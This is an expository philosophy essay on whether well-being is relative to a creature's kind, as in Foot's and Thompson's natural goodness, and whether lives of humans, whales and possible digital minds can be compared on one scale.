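# Flourishing relative to a kind, and whether well-being can be compared across different kinds of mind

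## Well-being and what it takes to compare two lives

Moral philosophers who study how well-being compares across kinds ask whether a thriving human being is better off than a thriving whale, and whether a thriving digital mind (one that runs on computer hardware and might fare well or badly) would be better off than either.

The problem is hardest for those who follow Aristotle in thinking that a creature flourishes when it lives well as the kind of creature it is. A whale does well by diving, feeding, calling to other whales and raising calves, while a human does well by other things, including friendship and reasoning. This account of well-being is kind-relative, meaning that the standard for each creature comes from its own kind. A whale and a human may each fully meet their own standard, and it is not obvious what further standard could rank the two. Part of this difficulty comes from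 kind-relativity, but part of it arises on any theory of well-being.

### Four theories of well-being

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value by noting that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Well-being can describe a whole life or part of one, and it can be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony. Philosophers mostly avoid the word "happiness" here because they want to allow that a plant's life might be good for the plant. The Greek *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness", seems to have applied only to human beings, so the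 modern use of "flourishing" for whales and oak trees is broader.

The usual classification of theories of well-being goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which divides them into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories. Clark complains in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* that the objective-list category has become an "everything else bin". Perfectionism often ends up in that category, but it needs separate treatment here.

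Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. A creature's nature affects what it enjoys but is not part of the standard for measuring its well-being, because a given amount of pleasure counts the same whoever feels it.

Desire theorists hold that an individual's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She gets what she wants when the desired thing actually happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. A whale and a human want different things, but the same standard applies to both, without reference to their kind.

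On an objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for someone even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. The same list might apply to every creature, but Fischer and Sebo (2023) point out in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* that the list might instead vary with a creature's form of life. A list that varies in this way refers to the creature's nature.

Perfectionists hold that well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature, either by developing and using one's natural capacities or by reaching one's natural ends. On this view, hunting and living in a pack are good for a wolf because of the kind of animal a wolf is. Modern Aristotelian accounts of flourishing are forms of perfectionism.

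These theories compete less directly than the classification suggests. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism answers a different question from the other three. Suppose that publishing a paper is good for a philosopher because it is an achievement. One can still ask why achievements are good for her, and the perfectionist replies that achievements of this sort fulfil her nature. A hedonist could also appeal to her nature, by saying that people are fundamentally subjects of experience and that a subject of experience does well by having good experiences. A whale is presumably a subject of experience too, so a perfectionist who described natures that broadly would have found one that humans and whales share, and perhaps a common measure of their well-being. An appeal to a creature's nature threatens comparison only when that nature is defined narrowly, such as *whale*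 or *human being*.

Prinzing's distinction also helps with a dispute about how general a theory of well-being should be. Most philosophers are invariabilists, who think that a single account holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly. Variabilists think that different accounts hold for different sorts of individual. Eden Lin, an invariabilist, objects that nobody can use perfectionism to support variabilism, since perfectionism is itself a single theory meant to be true of everyone. Prinzing replies that both views can hold at different levels, since every creature does well by fulfilling its nature, but what fulfils it differs so much from kind to kind that no one list of goods, and no one measure such as pleasure, covers them all. Aristotelians can accept that reply, but a formula that applies to all creatures does not by itself provide a scale for comparing their well-being.

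### Who is better off, and who gains more

Suppose a sum of money could either quiet the shipping lanes where a whale feeds or pay for a human's hip operation. Someone deciding between them might compare levels of well-being, by asking which of the two is worse off now, or differences in well-being, by asking which would gain more from the money. These comparisons can support different choices, since the money may do less for the one who is worse off.

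The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between comparing people's levels of well-being and comparing differences in their well-being. In an example from *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008), a person with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can work out which friend would enjoy it most without knowing which friend has the better life. Let H(*a*) be how well off the human is in situation *a*, and W(*b*) how well off the whale is in situation *b*. Comparing levels means finding out whether H(*a*) is greater than W(*b*). Comparing differences means finding out whether H(*a*′) − H(*a*) is greater than W(*b*′) − W(*b*), where *a*′ and *b*′ are the situations after some change. Utilitarians need to compare differences because they want the largest total of well-being, while followers of John Rawls who give priority to the worst off need to compare levels. *Well-Being Measurement*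 (Adler and Decancq 2021) adds that both comparisons also arise within a single life, as when someone asks whether she is better off than last year, or whether moving house did her more good than changing jobs.

The conclusions we can draw from well-being numbers depend on the kind of scale used. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information in them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the hardness of minerals as an example of an *ordinal* scale. Only the order of the numbers matters on such a scale, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. An ordinal scale of whale well-being would show that this year was better than last year, but not by how much.

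On an *interval* scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and a formula of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b* converts readings between them. The zero is a convention, so ratios of readings are meaningless. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. A rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18. Economists call a measure of well-being *cardinal* if differences on it can be compared in this way.

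A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a zero that is not set by convention. It makes sense to call one quantity twice another only on such a scale. For well-being, the natural candidate for zero is the point below which a life is worse than no life at all. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* treats a ratio scale with such a zero as necessary for judging whether a life is good or bad overall, and notes that the zero is difficult to locate even for humans. It is an open question whether a typical farmed chicken or a wild cod lives above or below that point.

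Building an interval scale requires evidence about differences, which for people can come from gambles. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of *A*′ or *B* to an even chance of *B*′ or *A*. If U measures how good each outcome is for her, and she prefers gambles with higher expected U, then ½U(*A*′) + ½U(*B*) is greater than ½U(*B*′) + ½U(*A*). Rearranging gives U(*A*′) − U(*A*) > U(*B*′) − U(*B*), so moving from *A* to *A*′ is a bigger gain for her than moving from *B* to *B*′. This procedure compares her gains with one another, but not with anyone else's.

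Harsanyi shows that if each individual has a cardinal scale of well-being and their levels are comparable, then their differences are comparable too. If a human and a whale are equally well off in one pair of situations, and equally well off at a higher level in another pair, then the human's rise between the two levels must equal the whale's. That rise serves as a common unit for measuring every other gain or loss in either life. The proof requires two such matches. If every possible human life were better than every possible whale life, there would be none, and we could always rank the human above the whale without knowing how a gain for the whale compares with a gain for the human.

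### Two sound scales with no conversion between them

Now suppose we could measure each life's well-being exactly, on an interval scale for its kind. The whale scale runs from 0, the worst life open to a whale, to 100, the best. The human scale runs from the worst human life to the best. The numbers below are invented.

| | Whale: bad year → good year | Human: bad year → good year | Better off in the good year | Gains more |
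|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own scale | 20 → 80 | 30 → 70 | no answer | no answer |
| Human figures carried over unchanged | 20 → 80 | 30 → 70 | whale | whale |
| Human figures multiplied by 3 | 20 → 80 | 90 → 210 | human | human |
| Human figures raised by 50 | 20 → 80 | 80 → 120 | human | whale |

All three conversions preserve everything in the original readings. Each creature's good year still scores higher than its bad year, and the ratio of any gain to any other gain within each life stays the same. But which creature is better off, and which gains more, depends on the conversion. We lack a reason to prefer one conversion to the others, and better instruments would not supply one, because the readings are already exact.

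Directly comparing the whale's 80 per cent of what a whale can have with the human's 70 per cent of what a human can have assumes that the best whale life is exactly as good as the best human life, and the worst exactly as bad. Whether that is true is a large part of the question. A natural zero for each creature would help a little. If zero marks the same level of well-being for both, a creature above it is better off than one below it. But when both are above zero, as a thriving whale and a thriving human surely are, we still don't know how the units of the two scales compare, so we can't rank the two lives.

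### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

A conversion may be missing because nobody has found it, or because there is none to find.

Heather Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, imagines giving crayfish to two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy, and scoring their reactions by their calls and heart rate. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or Sneezy may enjoy them just as much but show it less. Knowing each otter's full range of scores doesn't settle which is true. Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180, so both reactions are a little under 60 per cent of the otter's own maximum. The otters like the crayfish about equally if they have the same capacity for enjoyment, but Paddy likes them twice as much if a given score reflects the same amount of enjoyment in any otter.

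Browning thinks the data don't settle the answer, but she does not doubt that there is one. She takes welfare to consist in feelings, and each otter's feelings have a definite intensity. Similar brains, or a shared evolutionary history, would be evidence for one assumption or the other. Harsanyi takes a similar view of people. He supposes that a single set of psychological laws determines how much satisfaction any person, given her make-up, gets from her circumstances. Our estimates of those laws are poor, and we will often misjudge people whose culture is far from our own, but that does not make our judgements meaningless.

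There is also a positive reason to think that the facts exist for two human beings. Adler and Decancq rely on the Same History Principle: if two people have the same attributes (health, income and so on) and the same preferences, they are equally well off. The principle also lets us compare differences in well-being. Suppose that one change would benefit Stacey more than another would, and that Thom's history before and after some change matches Stacey's before and after the less beneficial one. Then Stacey's larger gain is also larger than Thom's. This is plausible even without a theory about what all good lives have in common. But a human and a whale never share a history in this sense, so the principle yields no comparison between them.

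The kind-relative philosopher doubts whether there is any fact to find about which of two creatures lives better. If we had complete accounts of the whale and the human, down to the intensity of every feeling, a hedonist could work out who is better off, provided that feelings in the two creatures are quantities of one sort. On a kind-relative account, the same information might establish how well the whale lives as a whale and how well the human lives as a human, and there might be no further truth about which of them lives better. Stevens's own examples give a parallel. A formula connects Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but no formula turns degrees Celsius into degrees of mineral hardness, and more knowledge of physics would not provide one.

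Hedonists may face this second difficulty too. Fischer and Sebo, who think welfare is probably a matter of experience, allow that experiences in silicon might be of a different type from experiences in animals, and that the two might then be incomparable even in principle. But some comparisons between kinds could have answers even if others don't. Someone might deny that there is any truth about whether the thriving whale or the thriving human is better off, and still accept that the thriving human is better off than a whale dying slowly in a net. Philosophers also disagree about whether two unranked lives would be incomparable, on a par, or related in some other way.

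The difference matters in practice. If there is a fact about how two lives compare and a person merely doesn't know it, she can gather evidence, or spread her confidence over the possible answers and act on the average, as Fischer and Sebo suggest doing when theories of welfare conflict. If there is no such fact, none of the possible answers is correct, and averaging the three conversions in the table would produce a number that measures nothing. The dispute over kind-relative accounts is mostly about whether such facts exist, and secondarily about how anyone could discover them.

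Some philosophers argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, able to turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. Both this claim and the opposing claim that humans would benefit just as much require a single scale for measuring the well-being of both kinds of mind. If each kind has its own standard of well-being, there may be no such scale.

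## How a living thing's kind sets a standard for it

The idea that each kind of creature has its own standard begins with an observation about the word "good". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), points out that nobody could learn in this way that something is a good car, because we can't tell that it is good before we know what it is. He calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" and "small" are also attributive, since a big flea is still a small animal.

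"Good" needs a noun to complete it, even when the speaker leaves the noun out. Someone who overhears that Seggie is good learns very little until she knows whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream. A good knife and a good stomach have different features, but Geach denies that this makes the word ambiguous. He compares it with "the square of", which has one meaning even though squaring 2 means multiplying it by 2 and squaring 3 means multiplying it by 3. Each number also has exactly one square. Similarly, once we know what stomachs do, which stomachs are good doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

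Geach also holds that calling something good or bad makes no sense unless we have a noun in mind, and one more specific than "thing" or "event". Critics reply that a person can think a nuclear missile is evil while admitting that it is an excellent missile. Aristotelians don't have to settle this dispute, because they need only the more modest claim that when we call an elephant sound, or an oak's roots good, "elephant" and "oak" supply the standard. They still have to explain how the name of a living kind could do this.

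### Judgments about a life form

"The Asian elephant has four legs" is a sentence one might find in a field guide. Its subject is a life form, the way of living characteristic of a kind of organism, rather than any particular elephant. Michael Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments and argues in *The Representation of Life* (1995) that they have a logic of their own. His teacher Philippa Foot built on his work in *Natural Goodness* (2001).

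A statement about a kind of living thing, such as "the Asian elephant has four legs", can be true without holding for every member, so an elephant with three legs does not refute it. It need not hold for most members either. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before they breed. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, makes the same point with an invented jellyfish, the umbrella jelly, which lays hundreds of eggs. The egg becomes a polyp and the polyp becomes an adult, but if even a sizeable proportion of the eggs completed this development, jellyfish would clog the seas within a few generations. "The egg becomes a polyp" is true because it describes how the animal develops, even though nearly every egg fails to do so.

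Natural-historical judgments also differ from statistical claims about majorities in that they can be combined. If the elephant has four legs and the elephant has a trunk, then the elephant has both. But in a herd where 60 per cent of the animals are female and 60 per cent are over twenty years old, as few as 20 per cent may be both. Combining enough true natural-historical judgments about elephants would give a description that no elephant has ever satisfied, because every real animal has something wrong with it.

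Thompson argues that we can't explain natural-historical judgments, such as the sentence about the elephant, as ordinary generalisations with an unspoken "in normal conditions", because we need such judgments to say which conditions are normal. He compares "water is a liquid" with "bobcats breed in spring". Water is liquid at room temperature, but room temperature is normal for us, not for water, which is just as much water when frozen. The conditions in which bobcats breed, such as a certain altitude or the release of a hormone in late winter, are part of how bobcats live, so anyone who spells them out is adding to the natural history of the bobcat.

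### From the life form to a verdict of defect

Suppose a landmine has taken a young elephant's leg. The reasoning that leads to a verdict on the animal has three premises:

1. The Asian elephant has four legs.
2. This animal is an Asian elephant.
3. This animal has only three legs.
4. So this animal is defective, as an Asian elephant, in that it lacks a leg.

None of the premises contains the word "good" or "ought". The first describes a life form, the second identifies the animal as an instance of it, and the third reports an observation. Thompson argues against reading the first premise as a claim that elephants ought to have four legs. "Ought" can also express what people want, as when they say that cockroaches ought to be killed. To pick out the right sense, we would have to say that this animal ought to have four legs *considering that it is an elephant*, which relies on the life form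 again. In his view, the standard comes from the facts about how elephants live.

Thompson contrasts inferring that a living thing is defective with inferring that it is odd. If most elephants in a camp wear bells and one doesn't, that elephant is odd for not wearing one, but what the others wear has little to do with its own condition. Whether an elephant is defective doesn't depend on how many others are like it. Three-legged elephants would still be defective even if landmines had maimed most of the elephants alive and made four legs unusual.

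The second premise matters as much as the first. The naturalist in Thompson's story mistakes the umbrella jelly for a cross jelly, a species she already knows. The specimen is badly deformed for a cross jelly, since its tentacles are too short, its bell is too thin and it has too many mouths. She then finds a reef full of similar animals, and another reef many miles to the south, too far away for the same pollution to have stunted them. She concludes that they are a new species and that her first specimen, though its body has not changed, was sound apart from a few broken tentacles.

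Foot restricts the first premise to features that have a function. For her, a feature of a plant or animal has a function if it plays a part in how that kind of organism maintains itself or reproduces. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she gave the example of two birds. A peacock needs his brightly coloured tail to get a mate, so a peacock with a dull tail is defective. The blue tit has a small patch of blue on its head, but as far as Foot knew the patch did nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one would be rare but not defective. If ornithologists found that the patch attracts mates, she would have to count its absence as a defect.

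A feature can also help an animal survive without being good in Foot's sense. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, discusses a deer that escapes predators because its colouring hides it, not because it runs fast. Deer characteristically escape by running, so Land thinks Foot must treat the camouflage's help as an accident. Foot made a related point about zoos, where a predator may do better because it lacks fierceness and still be a defective predator. Her standard measures how far an animal lives in the way its kind lives, not how long it lives or how many young it leaves.

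### Living things and human virtue

Foot confines natural goodness to living things because only they have activities that can go right or wrong by a standard of their own. A fern grows by dividing its cells, and blight can make its growth go wrong. A rubbish heap also grows, but its growth cannot malfunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes. Machines do malfunction, but by standards that seem to depend on what people make and use them for. Land adds that a living thing can benefit or suffer, though whether an elephant benefits from being a sound elephant is a separate question.

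Foot then applied the same pattern of judgment to human character. Human beings act for reasons, so they can have defects of the will, which no plant or fox can have. She told Voorhoeve that animals that liked alcohol and had a steady supply would probably drink themselves to death, whereas a person can see what drink is doing to her and hold back. Foot saw no reason to put the human need for temperance in a different category from a deer's need for swiftness, so she counted intemperance, injustice and cowardice as natural defects in a human being.

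This view does not require people to live by the standards of survival and reproduction. Foot held that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice, because human good differs from the good of plants and animals. Thompson adds that if practical reason is a capacity like sight, other rational species could have it in other forms, with other standards. A cat can't see a tomato ripen as a human being can, but its eyes are not defective. Likewise, another species might reason soundly while caring only about its members' own long-term interests, and we could not call them unjust in the sense in which injustice is a defect in us.

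### Which kind an organism belongs to

The examples so far assume that each organism belongs to one kind, but it may belong to several. Thompson mentions a dog that is badly deformed as a dog but wins prizes at a St Bernard show, and a stunted pine that wins prizes as a bonsai. Breeders and gardeners set these rival standards, so the Aristotelian can set them aside as reflections of human tastes, though other rival kinds are harder to dismiss.

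Suppose that bull elephants of some species dig and fight with their tusks, but poachers in one forest have shot tusked bulls for so long that most bulls there now grow none. A tuskless bull in that forest is defective as a member of his species. He may be sound as a member of the local population, which lives by other means. If we class organisms by how well they pass on their genes, he is better equipped than a bull with tusks. All three descriptions are true of him, and we get a different answer for each when we infer defects from his life form.

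Voorhoeve put a version of this problem to Foot, asking why the species should set the standard and not the herd, the family or the society. Foot replied that foxes that move into cities need speed less than country foxes do, and that one might well judge them differently. She didn't think it mattered exactly where such judgments stop applying. Her only objection was to narrowing the circumstances at will, as far as the conditions of a zoo. She likewise thought that some standards for people vary with ways of life, but that human beings everywhere need courage, temperance and wisdom.

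That answer is good enough for showing that such judgments exist and that moral judgments are among them. It is less satisfactory for judging how well a particular creature is doing by the standard of its kind, since the result may depend on how broadly we define the kind. Land offers two reasons for giving priority to the life form. The first is that an organism may belong to its other kinds only because it already has a certain life form. The second is that evaluation makes sense only where something can benefit. An elephant with a life to lead can benefit, but an elephant considered as a carrier of genes does not obviously do so. This second reason counts against treating genetic success as the standard, but it does not help us choose between the species and the forest population, because the bull has a life to lead under both descriptions.

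### Function and natural selection

Evolutionary biology makes the choice of kind look even more arbitrary. Biologists find populations whose members vary, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. They do not assume that all elephants share an essence that some fail to match. Unless a landmine or a disease caused the difference, a biologist may see no reason to call an unusual elephant defective, since the difference could be the start of a new adaptation.

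Critics also object to Foot's use of function to describe living things. A common biological account ties function to natural selection, so that the heart's function is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. If Foot's judgments about peacocks and deer rest on such functions, so must her judgments about human beings. But natural selection is unlikely to have made us maximally virtuous, since well-timed dishonesty may have served our ancestors very well. If she means something else by function, critics doubt that we judge plants and animals by it. If we don't, her parallel between those judgments and judgments of human virtue fails.

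Foot used "function" to mean what a feature does in the lives of the creatures that have it, whereas to call a feature an adaptation is to make a claim about the history of a species. When William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood round the body, he did not need to know how animals came to have hearts. *The Representation of Life* states that natural-historical judgments are "in no sense hypotheses about the past", so they could be true of a species whatever its origin.

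Thompson and other defenders go further, arguing that biologists rely on life forms too. When an amoeba's chromosomes double and separate, the amoeba is reproducing, but the same process in a human cell is part of growth or repair. Closer study of the cell will not show which is happening, because that depends on how amoebas and human beings live. Similarly, a naturalist can identify the reproductive organs of a jellyfish that has never reproduced and never will, but only by drawing on what she knows of its kind. On this view, the life form is part of how we understand anything as an organism, rather than a theory that competes with Darwin's, and biologists had to think of elephants as eating, growing and breeding before they could ask how elephants evolved.

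This is a good reply to the charge that Foot got her biology wrong. But we might be unable to describe organisms without using life forms even if nature contained no such things. Lewens's *Species natures* (2020) defends the view that we project life forms onto the living world. It also raises the problem of underdetermination, since it is unclear what makes natural-historical judgments true if neither statistics nor evolutionary history does. Two naturalists might agree about every recorded case in which a chimpanzee killed an infant and still disagree about whether killing infants is part of how the chimpanzee lives.

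Further observation can often narrow such disagreements. If male chimpanzees kill infants so that the mothers will be ready to mate sooner, they should spare their own offspring, and fieldworkers can check whether they do. Disagreements about human beings are harder to settle, because survival and reproduction no longer determine what counts as a function. Land concludes that we may be unable to tell which widespread human traits contribute to a good human life in the right way and which do so by accident. Thompson accepts that we don't discover the place of justice in human life by studying human beings from outside. He thinks we know it from within, as creatures who already treat justice as a reason to act. The defenders' reply therefore supports a standard for the elephant's legs better than it supports one for human justice, which rests largely on a conviction that a sceptic need not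 share.

### Verdicts on two creatures of different kinds

If these difficulties were solved, so that each organism had one life form and we knew its natural history completely, we could say that the young elephant is defective because it lacks a leg and that a certain fox has no defects. We could add that the fox meets the standard for foxes more fully than the elephant meets the standard for elephants. But it would not follow that the fox has the better life, because each verdict relates one animal to its own life form, and no premise behind either verdict relates the two life forms to each other.

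Counting defects would not supply the missing premise. The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, and a jelly that has lost one has a single defect, as the elephant does. Thompson's rule does not weight these losses. It does not even rank all elephants, since it does not settle whether a lame elephant is a worse specimen than a blind one.

In Geach's example, "big" needs a noun just as "good" does, so a flea can be big for a flea while an elephant is small for an elephant. We can still compare their sizes on a common scale, because both have a length in centimetres that we can measure without knowing what kind of animal each one is. The dependence of "good" on a noun is therefore not enough to rule out comparison between kinds. But we use no similar measure when we judge an elephant sound or defective. The whole standard comes from its life form, and without it we have no basis for comparing an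 elephant with a fox.

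## Being good for a creature and being a good one of its kind

A deer with no defects may still have a bad life because it spends that life in a small cage. Foot's theory is about what makes a deer a good deer, and how well things go for the deer is a further question. This matters because the case against comparing a human's well-being with a fox's starts from the premise that a creature's kind sets the standard for how well its life goes for it. That premise does not follow from a standard for good specimens alone. According to von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, Foot and Thompson were not taking part in debates about well-being, since their subject was what makes something a good one of its kind. But Foot did write about what benefits living things, and some of her followers think her theory already contains an account of it.

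### Lott's reading of Foot

Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, finds four connected notions in Foot's work. *The good of* a deer is the life characteristic of deer. A particular deer is *good as* a deer if it is sound by the standard of that life. Something is *good for* a deer if it helps that deer to live such a life, or is part of living it. The fourth notion is that of *goods*, or good things, such as affection and friendship in a human life. Lott separates goods from what is good for someone because saying that a person rightly wants a thing does not imply that it benefits her. He adds only that something cannot be a good in a creature's life unless pursuing or enjoying that sort of thing belongs to the good of its kind.

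Lott then draws a distinction that Foot left implicit, between having a sound capacity and exercising it without hindrance. Aristotelians call these first and second actuality. An elephant with healthy lungs has the capacity to breathe wherever it is, but it can exercise that capacity in a forest in Sri Lanka and not at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. On Lott's reading, the elephant's good consists in exercising its capacities over its life, and whatever furthers that exercise benefits it. Since an elephant can't breathe properly without sound lungs, being good as an elephant is tied to faring well by definition, not just as a rule that usually holds.

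This fits Foot's remark about two ways to benefit an animal. St Jerome restored a capacity when he healed the lion's paw, while Noah sheltered his animals from a flood that would have stopped them from using their capacities.

### The deer, the wolf and the elk

Foot herself gave the best-known counterexample to a tight link between a creature's soundness and its benefit. The swiftest deer in a herd runs ahead of the others and falls into a hunter's trap. Because the deer is harmed by the speed that makes it excellent, some readers have concluded that Foot thought a creature's excellence need not benefit it.

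Lott replies that the trap is what harms the deer. It stops the deer from running, feeding and mating, and if it breaks a leg it also damages a capacity. Swiftness led to the harm but isn't itself a harm. This answers the objection, but it also concedes that well-being can't be soundness. A slow deer is still defective, as Levy (2009) notes, even when the swift one is in the trap. But the slow deer is now browsing in the woods, and if the trap has left the swift deer's legs unhurt, the swift deer is the sounder of the two and the worse off. At most, well-being is the exercise of sound capacities, though the standard for that exercise may still come from the kind.

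A wolf in a zoo raises a different difficulty. Wolves characteristically hunt in packs and don't take meat from a keeper. Yet the meat benefits the wolf, which arguably does better than wild wolves because hunting is hard and dangerous. This suggests that something can be good for a wolf without being part of how wolves flourish as a kind.

Lott answers in two steps. First, he says the meat benefits the wolf because it keeps the wolf's organs working, and what counts as healthy food for a wolf depends on how wolves digest. Second, he says the wolf is still worse off in that it doesn't hunt. The first step is convincing, but the second is less so. A wolf that paces its cage is plainly missing something, but a hedonist can explain that by its frustration. The two accounts disagree only about a wolf that has never hunted, feels no urge to, and doesn't suffer in mood or health as a result. Lott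 has to say that this wolf is missing part of its good. He must say the same of Levy's free-riding wolf, which shares the pack's kills without joining the hunt, and which Levy counts as defective even if it doesn't suffer from its defect. Someone who hasn't already accepted Lott's theory will find it hard to see why a well-fed wolf that avoids the risks of hunting is worse off for being idle.

Bull elk seem to show, conversely, that part of a creature's characteristic life can be bad for it. In the autumn rut the bulls fight over the females, and some are hurt or die. Lott thinks that using its capacity to fight is good for a bull, but that injury is bad because it stops the bull from doing other things that elk do. He allows that elk might be better off with a safer way of breeding, but only because it would leave them freer to live as elk. If they settled their disputes by debate and a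 vote, they would no longer be elk, so that arrangement could not be good for an elk.

Lott is less comfortable with the fact that each bull is trying to stop another from breeding. He rejects the reply that losing may be as characteristic of bull elk as winning, and so no misfortune, just as sterility is characteristic of worker honeybees and no misfortune for them. The losing bull has working reproductive capacities and is trying to use them, which isn't true of the worker bee. Lott accepts that in some species one animal may achieve its good only by keeping others from achieving theirs. He denies that human beings are like this, but admits that Foot's four notions don't guarantee it.

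All three of Lott's replies depend on the claim that the good of a kind determines what counts as harm to its members. If that is true, no animal can be a counterexample, because any apparent harm in its characteristic life will count as an obstacle to some other part of that life. This makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't give a hedonist, who explains the same injuries by the pain they cause, any reason to adopt it.

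### An argument from sunshine and milk

Groll and Lott give a more direct argument in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?* They begin by admitting that there seems to be a gap between what is good for a creature and what makes it a good one of its kind. A mayfly might be excellent as a mayfly and still have a life that is bad for it. There also seems to be at least some reason to provide what is good for a creature, whereas no one obviously has a reason to provide something just because it would make the creature a better specimen.

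They try to close the gap by looking at things that benefit living creatures. Sunshine is good for a cactus, a mountain stream for a salmon, and mother's milk for a human infant. Each enables the creature to carry on the activities of its kind. They argue that sunshine could hardly benefit the cactus if the life it made possible were not itself good for the cactus.

The examples show only that the means of doing well vary from kind to kind, which no theory of well-being denies. Hurka (2021), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, makes this point about Richard Kraut's example of oats, which are good for horses but not for people. Oats may be good for horses because of their effects, and those effects could be good for the same reasons in every species. A hedonist can say that milk is good for the infant because it prevents hunger and leads to years of enjoyable life. The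 cactus is a better case for Groll and Lott, since it presumably enjoys nothing. But oil changes are "good for" a car, and nobody concludes that the car has well-being. Christine Korsgaard similarly distinguishes a thing's functional good, which keeps it working well, from a final good, which is worth having as an end. Groll and Lott need the cactus to have more than a functional good.

### Sumner's objection

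L. W. Sumner thinks that theories of this sort conflate two kinds of value. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he calls the value of a benefit *prudential* and treats it as relative to a subject. *Perfectionist* value is the goodness of a thing as one of its kind, as when we call someone a good human being. He thinks the two can differ for subjects with a point of view and concerns of their own. His example is a talented philosopher who is miserable in the profession and would be much happier in an easygoing life that makes little use of those talents. The easygoing life has less excellence in it but seems better for the philosopher.

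Hurka doubts that Sumner's own definitions support the charge. If prudential value requires only some relation to the subject, a theory on which your good is the development of *your* nature meets the requirement. Sumner can rule out such a theory only by adding that a benefit must depend on the subject's attitudes, which the Aristotelian denies. Haybron (*Well-Being and Virtue*, 2007) also finds the accusation of confusion too strong. Most perfectionists know that "excellent" and "well off" mean different things. They claim that being well off *consists in* excellence, much as a chemist can say that water is H₂O while knowing that "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning.

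Haybron nevertheless thinks the claim is false, and his example is more careful than Sumner's. Angela, a senior British diplomat, is 62 and about to retire to Tuscany with her husband, near friends and grandchildren. When a crisis breaks out abroad, she agrees to take a demanding post for which she is the best candidate. She serves well for six years, has five quiet years of retirement, and dies of a stroke that would have killed her then anyway. Her years in the post are more admirable than retirement would have been, make fuller use of her abilities, and are not unpleasant on the whole. Yet she seems to have given something up. Some Aristotelians say that a truly virtuous person never sees acting well as a sacrifice. Haybron answers that Angela would rightly feel insulted if her superiors treated her sacrifice as nothing.

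A second case raises a problem for the notion of excellence. Frank, a successful artist with many friends and hobbies, takes in a severely disabled boy whose parents have died. He cares for the boy lovingly and has little time for anything else. His life becomes more admirable but uses fewer of his human capacities. If flourishing means the full use of those capacities, Frank would have flourished more by leaving the boy to an institution, and the link between flourishing and virtue weakens. If flourishing means living admirably, Frank is better off for having given up most of what he enjoyed, which is hard to believe.

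Foot would have resisted the second half of that dilemma. She argued that helping a pair of murderers carry on with their way of life would not benefit them, and concluded that the human good excludes wickedness. In her view, people whom the Nazis put to death for their resistance gave up their happiness in one sense but not in another, because a life they could keep only by collaborating would not have been happiness for them. But Haybron asks us to consider a slaveholder with a loving family, a comfortable estate and his neighbours' respect. We can easily say that he lives badly, but it is much harder to say what he himself is missing. Our reluctance to call such a life good may reflect what we admire and would choose, rather than a judgment about whether the life is good for him.

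Haybron distinguishes well-being from excellence by how we use the two ideas. Well-being is a *success* value. It concerns whether a creature achieves its goals, and we attend to it when deciding who needs help. He counts among these goals an organism's tendencies to grow, to welcome some things and to recoil from others. Excellence is a *performance* value. It concerns doing things well or being a good example of one's kind, and it guides our choice of whom to admire, trust or imitate. A creature can meet a standard of performance that is unrelated to any of its goals, and may even feel only pain at doing so.

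This helps to explain Lott's trouble with the elk. Losing bulls are part of the natural history of elk, just as sterile workers are part of the natural history of honeybees. Lott thinks that the losing bull misses out and the sterile worker doesn't, partly because the bull is *trying* to breed. That reason depends on what this bull wants as well as on how elk live. Most animals want to do what is normal for their kind, as deer want to run from wolves and wolves want to hunt. Lott's account therefore gives believable results about most animals, but those results are weak evidence for it because Haybron's account gives nearly all of them too.

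### The bare formula

In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey (2024) reduces the Aristotelian view to a formula: the good for an *x* is flourishing as an *x*. To flourish as an *x* is to develop and exercise the characteristic capacities of *x*s with excellence. Dorsey takes the formula as a direct claim about what the benefit is, whereas Prinzing took perfectionism to explain why other goods benefit us. The formula joins the two notions that Sumner separates, but we can't apply it to a particular creature until we know what to put for *x*. Dorsey himself could be classed as a human being, a philosopher, an omnivore or a fan of the Kansas City Royals.

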